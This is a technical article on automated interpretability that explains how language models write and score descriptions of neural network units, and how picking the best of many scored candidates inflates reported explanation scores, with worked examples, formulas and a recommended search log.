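# Selection effects and multiple comparisons when reporting the best-scoring explanation of a model's internals

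## How explanations are generated, scored and chosen automatically

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. A large network has hundreds of thousands of these parts or more, too many for people to inspect by hand, so researchers use software to write and grade the descriptions. Many systems generate several descriptions of each part, grade them all and publish the one with the highest grade. That grade tends to be too high, a statistical problem that arises whenever someone searches through many options with an imperfect measure.

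### Units and activations

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number, called its activation, for each input. The simplest unit is one neuron. A unit can also be a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses the activity of one layer as a mixture of a few features from a very large list. Researchers adopted these features because most single neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they are active in largely unrelated contexts.

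A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has an activation at every token. One such unit is neuron 8,883 in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) list some of the texts on which it is most active: a legal notice in capitals that contains "ABLE", a bug report marked "NOTABUG", and an Italian sentence about dark matter that contains "stabilito". The texts are on unrelated topics, but all contain the letters "ab". The best description the team obtained is a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

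Here, an explanation is a short text or logical formula that specifies which inputs make a unit active. It doesn't describe the unit's effect on the model's output, though some units are more naturally described by that effect. For example, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a feature that makes the model more likely to produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

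### The explain-then-score loop

Most current systems build on a method from OpenAI, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They wanted to understand GPT-2 XL, the subject model. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which wrote an explanation for each neuron, and the simulator, which tested it.

1. The team ran a large body of text through the subject model and recorded the neuron's activation at every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the quantity as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each.
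2. They took the handful of excerpts with the highest activations (five, in the same account) and showed them to the explainer, with the activation written beside each token. The explainer replied with a short description.
3. They gave that description to the simulator together with excerpts the explainer had not seen. The simulator had no access to the real activations. It predicted a value from 0 to 10 for each token, and the team took the average of those eleven values, weighted by the probability the simulator gave to each.
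4. They computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This was the explanation's score.

Sources differ on the quantities, but the logic is the same. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives the figures as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.

Two compromises in this design have lasted. First, neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts, which takes less compute but no longer represents ordinary text. Second, they mostly used correlation as a stand-in for a more demanding test that required a lot of compute. That test replaces the subject model's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much its output changes.

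OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) retested the 0.6% of neurons with the best scores, treating each explanation as a set of yes-or-no predictions. Precision was 0.64, so the neuron was active in 64% of the cases where the explanation implied it should be. Recall was 0.50, so the explanations covered only half of the real activity. Any group picked for its high scores will tend to do somewhat worse on a retest, but this retest also used a different measure, so the weaker results can't be attributed to selection alone.

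### The scores in use

Simulation scoring (step 4 above) computes the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as the chance level. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion.

Simulation is slow because the scorer must produce a number for every token. Two faster scores use yes-or-no answers instead. In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a set of whole passages, then tries to pick out the passages that activate the unit. In fuzzing, each passage has certain tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether those are the tokens where the unit is active. An explanation that names the right words but omits the context in which they activate the unit can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection, which is a reason to run both.

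The usual summary of either test is accuracy, the share of right answers. Its chance level depends on the mix of examples. EleutherAI, the open research group behind both tests, at first used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per feature for detection. A scorer that answered "yes" every time would be right on 50 of 70, an accuracy of 0.71, without reading anything. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers on activating passages with the share on non-activating ones and gives this scorer 0.5. The later study by Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each, so ordinary accuracy has a chance level of 0.5.

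If the scorer also gives a degree of confidence for each example, one can compute the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly drawn activating example gets a higher confidence than a randomly drawn non-activating one, with ties counting half. The AUC runs from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Another, older family of methods, mostly from computer vision, doesn't use a language model. Researchers start with a dataset in which people have labelled the concepts in each image or part of an image. The candidate explanations are these labels, or formulas that combine them with AND, OR and NOT, and the method searches for the one that best matches the unit. The classic score is intersection over union (IoU). A threshold first turns each activation into on or off. IoU is then the number of inputs where the unit is on and the concept is present, divided by the number where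 at least one of the two holds. AUC also works for labelled concepts. It is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random input without it.

IoU runs from 0 to 1 but has no fixed chance level. If a unit is on for 5% of inputs and an unrelated concept is present in 5%, their IoU will be about 0.03. If both figures are 50%, it will be about 0.33. An IoU of 0.2 would be well above chance in the first case and below it in the second, so interpreting a score requires knowing how often the unit is active and how often the concept appears.

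These scores only partly agree with one another. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 feature explanations. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automatic scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Eight inputs, scored by hand

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose an explainer drafts three explanations of it: A, "the word *stop*", which is too broad; B, "*stop* after *don't*", which is too narrow; and C, "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*". The inputs and activations here are invented. A 1 means that someone taking the explanation literally would expect the feature to be active.

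| Input | Activation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please don't stop now | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| we don't stop here | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| it won't stop raining | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| she won't stop talking | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the next bus stop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| stop at the corner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a cup of tea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the river rose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take A. Its predictions are right on six inputs out of eight, so accuracy is 0.75. Feature and prediction are both on for four inputs, and at least one of them is on for six, so IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. For AUC there are 16 ways to pair an active input with an inactive one. A ranks eight of those pairs correctly and ties on the other eight, which gives (8 + 4)/16 = 0.75. For the correlation, subtract the mean from each column (4 for the activations, 0.75 for the predictions), multiply the two deviations for each input and add up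 the products, which gives 8. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, √(136 × 1.5) ≈ 14.3. The result is 0.56. The same arithmetic for B and C gives this:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

C wins on every score. Its correlation is below 1 only because a yes-or-no prediction cannot capture the difference between a 6 and a 10. If the explainer had not proposed C, A would win on IoU, B would win on correlation because the feature happens to be strongest after "don't", and the two would tie on accuracy. Changing a single example could break that tie without making either explanation better or worse. If "stop at the corner" had been another sentence about tea, A would have scored 0.88 on accuracy and won. If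 one of the "won't" sentences had been a "don't" sentence, B would have won by the same margin.

### Choosing an explanation and estimating how good it is

Real systems choose among candidate explanations for every unit. For the "ab" neuron, Choi and colleagues show five descriptions with simulation scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, and they kept the one that scored 0.86. The rejected descriptions include "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which is a plausible guess from the excerpts. To label all 458,752 neurons of this type in the model, they sampled 25 descriptions per neuron and kept the best, and they call this sampling their most effective way of improving quality. *NeuronScope* (2026) goes further by defining the explanation it seeks as the highest-scoring text among all candidates.

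People can also choose between explanations informally. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, shows two explanations of one feature in Google's Gemma-2-27B, written by different models with different prompts. One is "Marvel comics and studios", and the other is a longer sentence about proper names from the Marvel franchise. Anyone who quotes the higher-scoring one has run a small search. Cheaper scoring makes larger searches easier, and Paulo and colleagues put the cost of detection and fuzzing at no more than a fifth of the cost of simulation.

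For the neuron with scores from 0.01 to 0.86, the choice is easy, and luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Often the candidates' scores are closer together, and luck matters more. If ten worthless explanations guessed by independent coin flips on the eight inputs above, there would be about a 79% chance that at least one got six or more right, which is as good as A or B. Every measured score depends partly on quality and partly on luck, and the highest-scoring candidate has usually had better luck than average. Its score is therefore higher, on average, than the same explanation would get on new examples, an effect called the winner's curse.

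Picking the candidate explanation with the highest score is a sensible way to choose one, but that score is a biased estimate of how good the explanation is. Choosing requires only that better candidates tend to score higher, while estimating quality requires the score itself to be accurate. If 25 candidates are equally good, for example, it does not matter which one the system keeps, but the winning score will still be too high.

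Scoring explanations on separate data does not remove the selection effect if the same data is also used to choose among them. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend that evaluation examples not overlap with those used to generate the explanation, which keeps an explainer from getting credit for patterns peculiar to the excerpts it was shown. Choi and colleagues followed this principle by generating descriptions from one portion of the text and scoring them on another, but they also used the second portion to choose among the 25 descriptions. For most of their results, they reported scores from that same portion because rescoring every winner on a third would have taken an estimated 116 hours of GPU time. They did use the third portion for their comparison with a human expert, and in a check on 100 neurons, scores on the second and third portions differed by 0.04 on average.

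Selection can also bias a comparison between methods if the units tested were chosen for scoring well under one of them. Lee and colleagues compared the original OpenAI prompt with four simpler ones. Part of their test used neurons whose published explanations, written by GPT-4 with the original prompt, had scored above 0.35. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the original prompt scored 0.228 on those neurons and the next best scored 0.225. On randomly drawn neurons the lead disappeared, with 0.121 for the original and 0.124 for the best alternative. Lee and colleagues attributed the lead to the way the neurons had been picked. The gaps are smaller than the standard errors, so the results cannot prove this explanation, but the comparison is still open to the objection that those neurons were selected for scoring well under one of the five prompts.

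## Recording what was searched before the winner was reported

Selection can raise a published explanation score at three points. A system picks the best of several candidate explanations for a unit, an author picks which units to show, and someone picks the corpus, scorer, metric and prompt, sometimes after seeing which combination scores highest. Readers can allow for these choices only if the researcher reports how many options there were, because the winning explanation alone doesn't show this.

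### Candidates, units and settings

Selection among candidates is the easiest kind to count, because software does it by a fixed procedure. Choi and colleagues generated 25 descriptions of each neuron's strongest positive activations and another 25 of its strongest negative ones, so they selected the descriptions in their database from about 23 million candidates. They had also trained their explainer on the results of an earlier search, using the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. They estimate that an untrained explainer would need 150 samples to match 50 from the trained one. "Best of 25" is accurate but omits this earlier search.

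Authors often select among units when they decide what to print. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) explains units in BERT, an older language model, and in models fitted to brain scans. Its table of sample explanations for brain regions includes only those that scored at least one standard deviation of the unit's response, and the caption gives this cut-off. A table selected this way gives examples of good results but can't show how common they are.

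A researcher can also adjust the unit itself to raise the score. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues started from random directions in activation space, had the explainer describe each one, adjusted the direction to raise the description's score, and repeated the cycle. In one layer, the resulting directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The useful things to record are the number of starting points and the number of steps, because a search over a continuous space leaves no list of rejected units to count.

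Settings are the hardest to count because people rarely keep their failed attempts. The metric is one such setting. EleutherAI warns that simulation scoring favours recall, so an explanation that is too broad can still get a high correlation. A researcher who tries both simulation and detection and reports whichever score looks better may also change which candidates win.

Choi and colleagues published the losing versions of their explainer prompt along with the winning one. They compared two ways of marking activations, several numbers of worked examples, and prompts with and without explicit reasoning steps. Most of these comparisons averaged over 1,000 or 2,000 neurons, which removes much of the chance variation from individual neurons. Averaging can't remove a bias that affects every neuron, such as a scorer's preference for one style of description. The team had trained their scorer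 on descriptions produced with their own format, so they repeated the format comparison on 100 neurons with a scorer without that training, and their format still won.

Some tools make this kind of selection easy. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a system in which the user enters a list of concepts, inspects the explanations, then adds or removes concepts and searches again. Each revision is another search over the same images. The system also splits a neuron's activations into five ranges and explains each range separately. With human-labelled concepts, the average IoU was 0.219 for the lowest range and 0.070 for the highest. The paper reports the average for all five ranges. Someone who quoted only the figure for the lowest range, instead of the highest, would triple the reported score without having found a better explanation.

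### Which count goes with which claim

Someone who reports that an explanation scores 0.86 should say how many candidate explanations they scored for that unit and whether the score comes from the same data they used to choose the explanation. If they chose the unit because its score was high, they should also say how many units they considered.

Calling an explanation the best compares it with a set of alternatives, so the author has to describe that set, which might be 25 samples from one explainer or every formula of up to three concepts. The author should also report whether the search covered the whole set and how close the runner-up's score was.

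A claim that some percentage of units are interpretable needs the most information, because it depends on the denominator, the threshold and the number of candidates per unit. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* reports that 1.7% of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, about 5,203 of 307,200, have explanation scores above 0.7. For the same explanations, the share is about 0.3% at the 0.8 threshold OpenAI used.

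The number of candidates can matter even more. In the earlier coin-flip example, suppose a unit counts as interpretable if its best explanation gets at least six of the eight inputs right. About 14% of units pass with one worthless candidate each, and about 79% pass with ten independent worthless candidates each. A percentage published without the number of candidates is therefore hard to interpret, and percentages from searches of different sizes aren't comparable.

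### How quickly a formula search grows

Methods that build explanations from labelled concepts can have enormous candidate sets. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a formula for the size. With m concepts, c connectives and at most n concepts per explanation, it is

N = Σ (k = 1 to n) c^(k−1) × m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1)

The second factor counts the ordered choices of k different concepts, and the first counts the ways to fill the k − 1 gaps between them with connectives. For 100 concepts, a maximum length of three, and the connectives AND, OR and AND NOT, the terms are:

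- one concept: 100
- two concepts: 3 × 100 × 99 = 29,700
- three concepts: 9 × 100 × 99 × 98 = 8,731,800

The total is 8,761,600 formulas of up to three concepts. Allowing a fourth would raise it to more than 2.5 billion. Broden, an image dataset researchers often use for this purpose, has 1,198 concepts, which gives about 15.4 billion formulas of up to three concepts.

Many of these formulas are duplicates. For example, "cat OR dog" and "dog OR cat" are counted separately but make identical predictions. The count includes 54 formulas for any three concepts, but only 23 are logically distinct. Removing the duplicates reduces the 100-concept total from 8.76 million to about 3.74 million.

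The data can create further duplicates. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has 25 concepts in La Rosa and Gilpin's setup, and no two ever cover the same pixel. So ANDing any two of them gives an empty region, and "car AND NOT road" is the same as "car". The 126,025 formulas in the nominal count pick out only 2,625 different non-empty regions.

Candidates can also overlap without being identical. If an explainer writes ten paraphrases of one idea, the scorer will make nearly the same predictions from all of them, so chance will raise or lower their scores together. In the coin-flip example, ten candidates that always gave the same answers would have a 14% chance of getting at least six right, the same as a single candidate. If they fell into three independent groups, with the same answers within each group, the chance that at least one group would do so would be about 37%.

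The effective number of comparisons is the number of independent candidates that would give the same chance of a lucky winner. It depends on how the candidates' scores vary together, so a list of explanations isn't enough to determine it. A log should therefore include the total number of candidates and enough detail to estimate how their scores are related. Treating every candidate as independent will usually overstate the chance of a lucky winner.

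### Finding the best formula on one dataset

Few searches score every formula. The usual method is beam search, which scores the single concepts, keeps the best few (five in these experiments), extends only those by adding each connective and concept, and repeats. On Broden, plain beam search scores about 54,000 formulas per unit, and the results of earlier rounds determine which ones it scores.

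La Rosa and Gilpin designed a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU in the whole search space. For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. It discards a branch whose upper limit is below a score that another branch is certain to achieve. On ResNet18, an image classifier, the search took about 96 minutes per unit using Broden, roughly the same as plain beam search, and calculated an exact IoU for only 47 formulas on average.

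The candidate count to record for this search is still 15.4 billion. The algorithm calculated exact scores for only 47 formulas, but it ruled out the rest by comparing them with the leaders on the same images. Counting only the 47 would make this search look like the smallest, although it was the most thorough.

La Rosa and Gilpin used this benchmark to check how often beam search had missed the best formula. In three image classifiers, with Broden's overlapping concepts, they found that it had done so between 10% and 40% of the time. The IoU averages below cover only the units for which the two searches gave different explanations.

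| Classifier | Beam-search explanations that were not optimal | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The optimal search scores 0.002 to 0.004 higher than beam search, a gain of 5% to 7%. Beam search examines a subset of the formulas that the optimal search covers, so the optimal search must score at least as high on these images, even for a unit whose activity is pure noise. The main experiments choose and score formulas on the same images, so they can't show whether the new formulas describe the units better.

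The gains could be real. Where the two searches disagree, the higher-IoU formula usually contains different concepts, often joined by AND or AND NOT, and beam search can miss such combinations because it cannot revisit an early choice. The gains could also come from peculiarities of this set of images, which a larger search has more opportunity to fit. Telling which is true would require scoring both formulas on images that neither search used.

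The percentage of units reported as interpretable depends partly on how thorough the search was, because even a small gain in IoU can change whether a unit counts. Researchers in this area commonly call a unit uninterpretable if its best IoU is below 0.04. In one of La Rosa and Gilpin's examples, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white" with an IoU of 0.036, while the optimal search found "(white AND table) OR sink" with 0.040, which brought the unit up to the threshold.

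Some of the disagreements were ties. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first implies that a ball pit in a dining room would not activate the unit, and the second implies that it would. The dataset has no such image, so both formulas have the same IoU and the data give no reason to prefer either. Ties of this kind made up 17% of the disagreements for ResNet18 and 27% for DenseNet161, and readers can't see them if a report prints only one winner.

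### What three published searches disclose

| Search | Candidates per unit | Data used to choose | Data used to report | Null baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 25 for each sign of activation | 25 validation excerpts: the 20 most activating and 5 random | The same excerpts for most results; separate test excerpts for the human comparison and a 100-neuron check | None |
| SASC, by Singh and colleagues | 5 | 20 synthetic sentences for each candidate | The same score that chose the winner | None in the main experiments |
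| Compositional explanations, in La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) | About 54,000 scored by plain beam search on Broden; 15.4 billion covered by the optimal search | The full probing dataset | The same dataset | None in the main experiments |

All three papers disclose enough to reconstruct the number of candidates. They also report scores from the same data they used to choose the winner, though Choi and colleagues do so only in part. None of the main experiments includes a null baseline, which would show how high the winning score gets when the same search has nothing to find.

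In Choi and colleagues' comparison with a human expert, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 on the test excerpts and the expert's averaged 0.55. The automatic system had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert had about three, so the result compares two procedures and doesn't show whether the system or the expert writes better first drafts. The team had also selected the expert from four people who wrote trial descriptions, choosing the one whose scores were consistently higher.

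SASC (Summarize and Score) finds the three-word phrases that most activate a unit and prompts GPT-3 for five summaries of what they have in common. For each summary, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that do not. The summary's score is the unit's average response to the sentences that fit minus its average response to those that do not. SASC returns the highest-scoring summary and its score.

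Because each candidate gets its own sentences, two paraphrases can receive very different scores. For one BERT unit, a person's explanation, "left. Verb. leaving, exiting", scored 4.44, while SASC's "leaving or being left" scored 0.90. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since the human version names the word itself, and some may come from the particular sentences GPT-3 wrote. If all candidates shared one set of sentences, chance would tend to raise or lower the scores of similar explanations together, and the effective number of comparisons would be smaller.

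There is good evidence that SASC's selection step picks better explanations. Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial units with known correct explanations. SASC found the correct explanation 88% of the time with selection and 75% without it. When they added noise to the responses used to propose candidates, the figures fell to 68% and 46%. These results don't depend on the winning score being accurate, because the researchers compared each chosen explanation with the known answer.

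The comparison with human explanations is harder to interpret. SASC's explanation scored higher than the human one for 61% of the BERT units tested, with a mean of 1.6 against 1.0. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the two can be of similar quality. But SASC had an advantage if the comparison reused the scores used to select its explanation from five candidates. If all five candidates and the human explanation were equally good and their scores differed only by independent chance, the best of the five would beat the human explanation 83% of the time (five times out of six). So if the scores were reused, a 61% win rate would be weak evidence that a typical SASC candidate is as good as a human explanation.

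### The minimum search log

A useful log lets someone else rebuild the competition that the winner came through. At a minimum, it should record:

- **Units.** How many units the researcher examined, how they chose them, and which ones they dropped and why.
- **Candidates.** Every explanation and its score, including the losers and ties, with the explainer, prompt and random seed that produced it. For a formula search, the concept list, connectives, maximum length and search rule can stand in for the full list.
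- **Data.** Which examples the system used to propose explanations, which to choose among them, and which to calculate the published score.
- **Predictions.** What the scorer predicted for each candidate on each example. These make it possible to estimate overlap and noise later without paying for the scoring again.
- **Settings.** Every corpus, scorer, scorer prompt, metric, activation range and threshold that anyone tried, and whether they settled on the final version before or after seeing results.
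- **Revisions.** How many times a person or an automated agent saw scores and tried again, and the rule for stopping.

The predictions take up the most space. Choi and colleagues' full run, with 23 million candidates on 25 excerpts of up to 95 tokens, would produce about 54 billion values. In a run of that size, a researcher could keep complete predictions for a random sample of units and only the candidates and their scores for the rest. The sample has to be random because choosing the best-scoring units would add another round of selection.

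## How far the best score overstates the explanation

Researchers can use a search log to estimate how far the winning score is likely to exceed the explanation's true score. The estimate depends on how many candidates were compared, how much they differ in true quality, and how much chance affects each score.

An explanation's true score is the score it would get from the same scorer on unlimited examples from the same source. This score can still misstate the explanation's quality, because a scorer can make the same kind of mistake on every example. The winner's curse concerns only the gap between the measured score and the true one.

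### Why the highest score tends to be too high

A measured score is the true score plus an error. The error averages zero for a candidate picked in advance, but above zero for the best-scoring one. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same bias for decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let W be the candidate with the highest measured score and B the candidate with the highest true score (they may be the same one). By definition, W's measured score is at least as high as B's, and its true score is no higher than B's. So W's error, its measured score minus its true score, is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because B is identified without using the measured scores, so W's average error must be zero or more.

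The proof does not assume that the errors are independent or normally distributed. It gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

The overstatement is easiest to calculate when K candidates are equally good and their errors are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The winner is then the candidate with the largest error. On average, that error lies κ_K standard deviations above the mean, where κ_K is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen.

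### A formula for candidates that differ in quality

Real candidates are rarely all equally good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for this. They study systems in which a language model rewrites a prompt and keeps the rewrite that scores best, but the algebra is the same for any set of scored candidates. Their model splits each score into three parts:

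measured score = true score + shared error + own error

The true scores vary around their mean with standard deviation s. The shared error is the same for every candidate and arises, for example, when the scoring examples happen to be easy. Each candidate also has its own error, with standard deviation e. All three parts are independent and normally distributed. The overstatement follows from these assumptions in five steps.

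1. The shared error raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't affect which candidate wins. It averages zero if the examples are a fresh random sample.
2. Without the shared error, the measured scores have a spread of σ = √(s² + e²).
3. The winner's measured score is therefore expected to be σ · κ_K above the average candidate's.
4. Only part of this lead is real. The share of the variance that comes from true differences is h² = s²/σ², the reliability ratio. A candidate that measures 10 points above the average is truly h² × 10 points above it, on average. The same holds for the winner, because anyone who has the scores already knows which candidate won, and the fact of winning adds no further information about quality.
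5. The rest of the lead is error:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

If h² is 1, the scores contain no candidate-specific error and the winner's score is right on average, whereas the winner's whole lead is error if h² is 0. The symbol comes from animal breeding, where it stands for heritability and breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

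### Sixteen candidates and 100 examples

Suppose an explainer writes 16 explanations of a feature. Their true accuracies average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A researcher scores all of them on the same 100 examples and reports the best.

The standard error of an accuracy near 0.70 on 100 examples is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100), or about 0.046. Some of that error is shared, because an example that is hard for one explanation is often hard for the others. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.5, half of the error variance is shared and half is each candidate's own, so the own error is 0.046 × √0.5, or about 0.032. The rest is arithmetic:

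- spread of measured scores: σ = √(0.03² + 0.032²) ≈ 0.044
- winner's measured lead over the average: 0.044 × 1.77 ≈ 0.078
- reliability ratio: h² = 0.03² / 0.044² ≈ 0.46
- real part of the lead: 0.46 × 0.078 ≈ 0.036
- overstatement: 0.54 × 0.078 ≈ 0.042

The best-scoring explanation has a measured accuracy of about 0.778, but its true accuracy is about 0.736. It is 3.6 percentage points better than a typical candidate, though it appears to be 7.8 points better.

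These figures are averages over many searches of this kind. The overstatement in a single search varies around 4.2 points with a standard deviation of about 4 points, partly because the shared error can push all the scores up or down. Roughly 15% of winners would have a measured score below their true score.

With 400 examples, each candidate's own error falls to 0.016 and the reliability ratio rises to 0.77. The overstatement drops from 4.2 points to 1.4. The winner is also a better explanation, with a true accuracy of about 0.747, because more reliable scores make it easier to pick a good candidate.

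If the 16 explanations are all equally good, with a true accuracy of exactly 0.70, the true spread is zero, and so is the reliability ratio. On 100 examples, the winner still scores about 0.70 + 0.032 × 1.77, or 0.757. The apparent gain of 5.7 points is all error. Using 400 examples would halve this error to 2.9 points.

A researcher can't tell from the winning score whether the candidates really differ, because 0.757 and 0.778 are both ordinary results in either case. The spread of all 16 scores should be about 0.044 if the candidates differ and 0.032 if they don't. But 16 scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the two cases are hard to tell apart for a single feature, and the researcher needs a separate measurement of the noise.

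### Number of examples

The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of scoring examples, with everything else unchanged. The overstatements come from unrounded figures.

| Scoring examples | Reliability ratio | Winner's measured accuracy | Winner's true accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.18 | 0.826 | 0.722 | 10.4 points |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.778 | 0.736 | 4.2 points |
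| 400 | 0.77 | 0.760 | 0.747 | 1.4 points |
| 1,600 | 0.93 | 0.755 | 0.751 | 0.4 points |

Selecting on the smallest test gives the highest reported accuracy but the worst explanation. If two teams search equally good sets of candidates, the one that uses fewer test examples could therefore report a higher score for a worse explanation.

Explanation scoring has often used small tests. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Bills and colleagues simulated activations on 5 to 10 new excerpts for each explanation. An excerpt contains dozens of tokens, but its tokens are related, so they provide less information than the same number of independent examples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, recommends calculating errors by group when test items come in related groups like this.

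### Number of candidates

The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, but slowly. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for κ_K that works for anything from two candidates to 100 million:

κ_K ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴

The expected maximum of K independent standard normal scores is about 2.50 for 100 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. The common shortcut √(2 ln K) is too high for small searches. For four candidates it gives 1.67, but the correct value is 1.03.

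| Candidates | Winner's measured accuracy | Winner's true accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.745 | 0.721 | 2.4 points |
| 16 | 0.778 | 0.736 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 0.811 | 0.751 | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.843 | 0.766 | 7.7 points |

In this example, increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 1,000 adds less to the overstatement than cutting the test from 100 examples to 25. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts κ_K at only about 6.45 even for 10 billion independent candidates, less than four times its value for 16.

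A larger search also finds better explanations, as long as the candidates differ in quality. The real and false parts of the lead grow in the same proportion, because the reliability ratio doesn't depend on the number of candidates, K. If all the candidates are equally good, a larger search increases only the overstatement.

### Shared errors and paraphrases

Scoring every candidate on the same examples reduces the bias. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler's paper in which two equally good options each have an even chance of measuring too high or too low by a fixed amount. If their errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one measures too high, and the higher score is too high on average. If their errors always agree, that chance is 50% and the winner's score has no bias.

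In the 16-candidate example, scoring each explanation on its own set of 100 examples would make the errors independent. Each explanation's own error would then be the full 0.046, and the overstatement would rise from 4.2 points to 6.8. SASC has this disadvantage because GPT-3 writes new test sentences for every candidate. A researcher who scores all the candidates on shared examples but puts the full 0.046 into the formula overestimates the bias by about 60%.

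The correlation of 0.5 in the example is an assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* uses the same figure in a worked case. According to that paper, scores on shared questions should be positively correlated even for unrelated models. In Hu and Tang's prompt experiments, 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to the individual candidate. That isn't quite the same quantity, because they measured each rewrite's gain over the existing prompt, so the error the rewrites share includes the existing prompt's error. For explanations, the correlation has to be estimated from the logged predictions.

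Paraphrases share almost all their errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the noise in the difference between two scores can fall to zero if the scores are perfectly correlated. If all 16 candidates again have a true accuracy of 0.70, raising the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the overstatement from 5.7 points to 2.6. A set of paraphrases therefore inflates the best score less than a varied set does, but choosing among them also gains little because they are all about equally good.

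If the 16 explanations were four ideas, each worded in four ways that always scored the same, the expected overstatement would be 2.4 points, the figure given above for four candidates.

### Heavy tails and minimum scores

The formula assumes that true quality follows a bell curve. If a few candidates are far worse than the rest, the formula underestimates the bias. Suppose 14 of the 16 explanations have a true accuracy of 0.711 and two have 0.621. The mean is still 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.03, so the formula still gives 4.2 points. But the two bad explanations almost never score highest, and the other 14 are equally accurate, so the top scorer leads the others in that group only because of error. The real overstatement is about 5.5 points.

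In the opposite pattern, with two explanations at 0.779 and the other 14 at 0.689, one of the top two usually scores highest, and the overstatement is only about 2 points. The standard deviation doesn't distinguish these cases, so it's worth looking at the whole list of scores before applying the formula.

Rules about which explanations to keep or publish can add to the bias. Suppose a system replaces an existing explanation only when a new one scores higher, and it tries a single candidate that is truly worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. Hu and Tang calculate that if the system accepts this candidate, the measured improvement will be too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. This bias comes from requiring a minimum score, since there was only one candidate. Publishing only explanations that score above some cut-off has a similar effect.

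### When the bias is negligible

The bias is small if the best candidate is clearly better than its rivals. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced and whose errors are independent with the same standard deviation. They express both the gap between adjacent true values and the overstatement in units of that standard deviation.

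| Gap between neighbouring options | Overstatement | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
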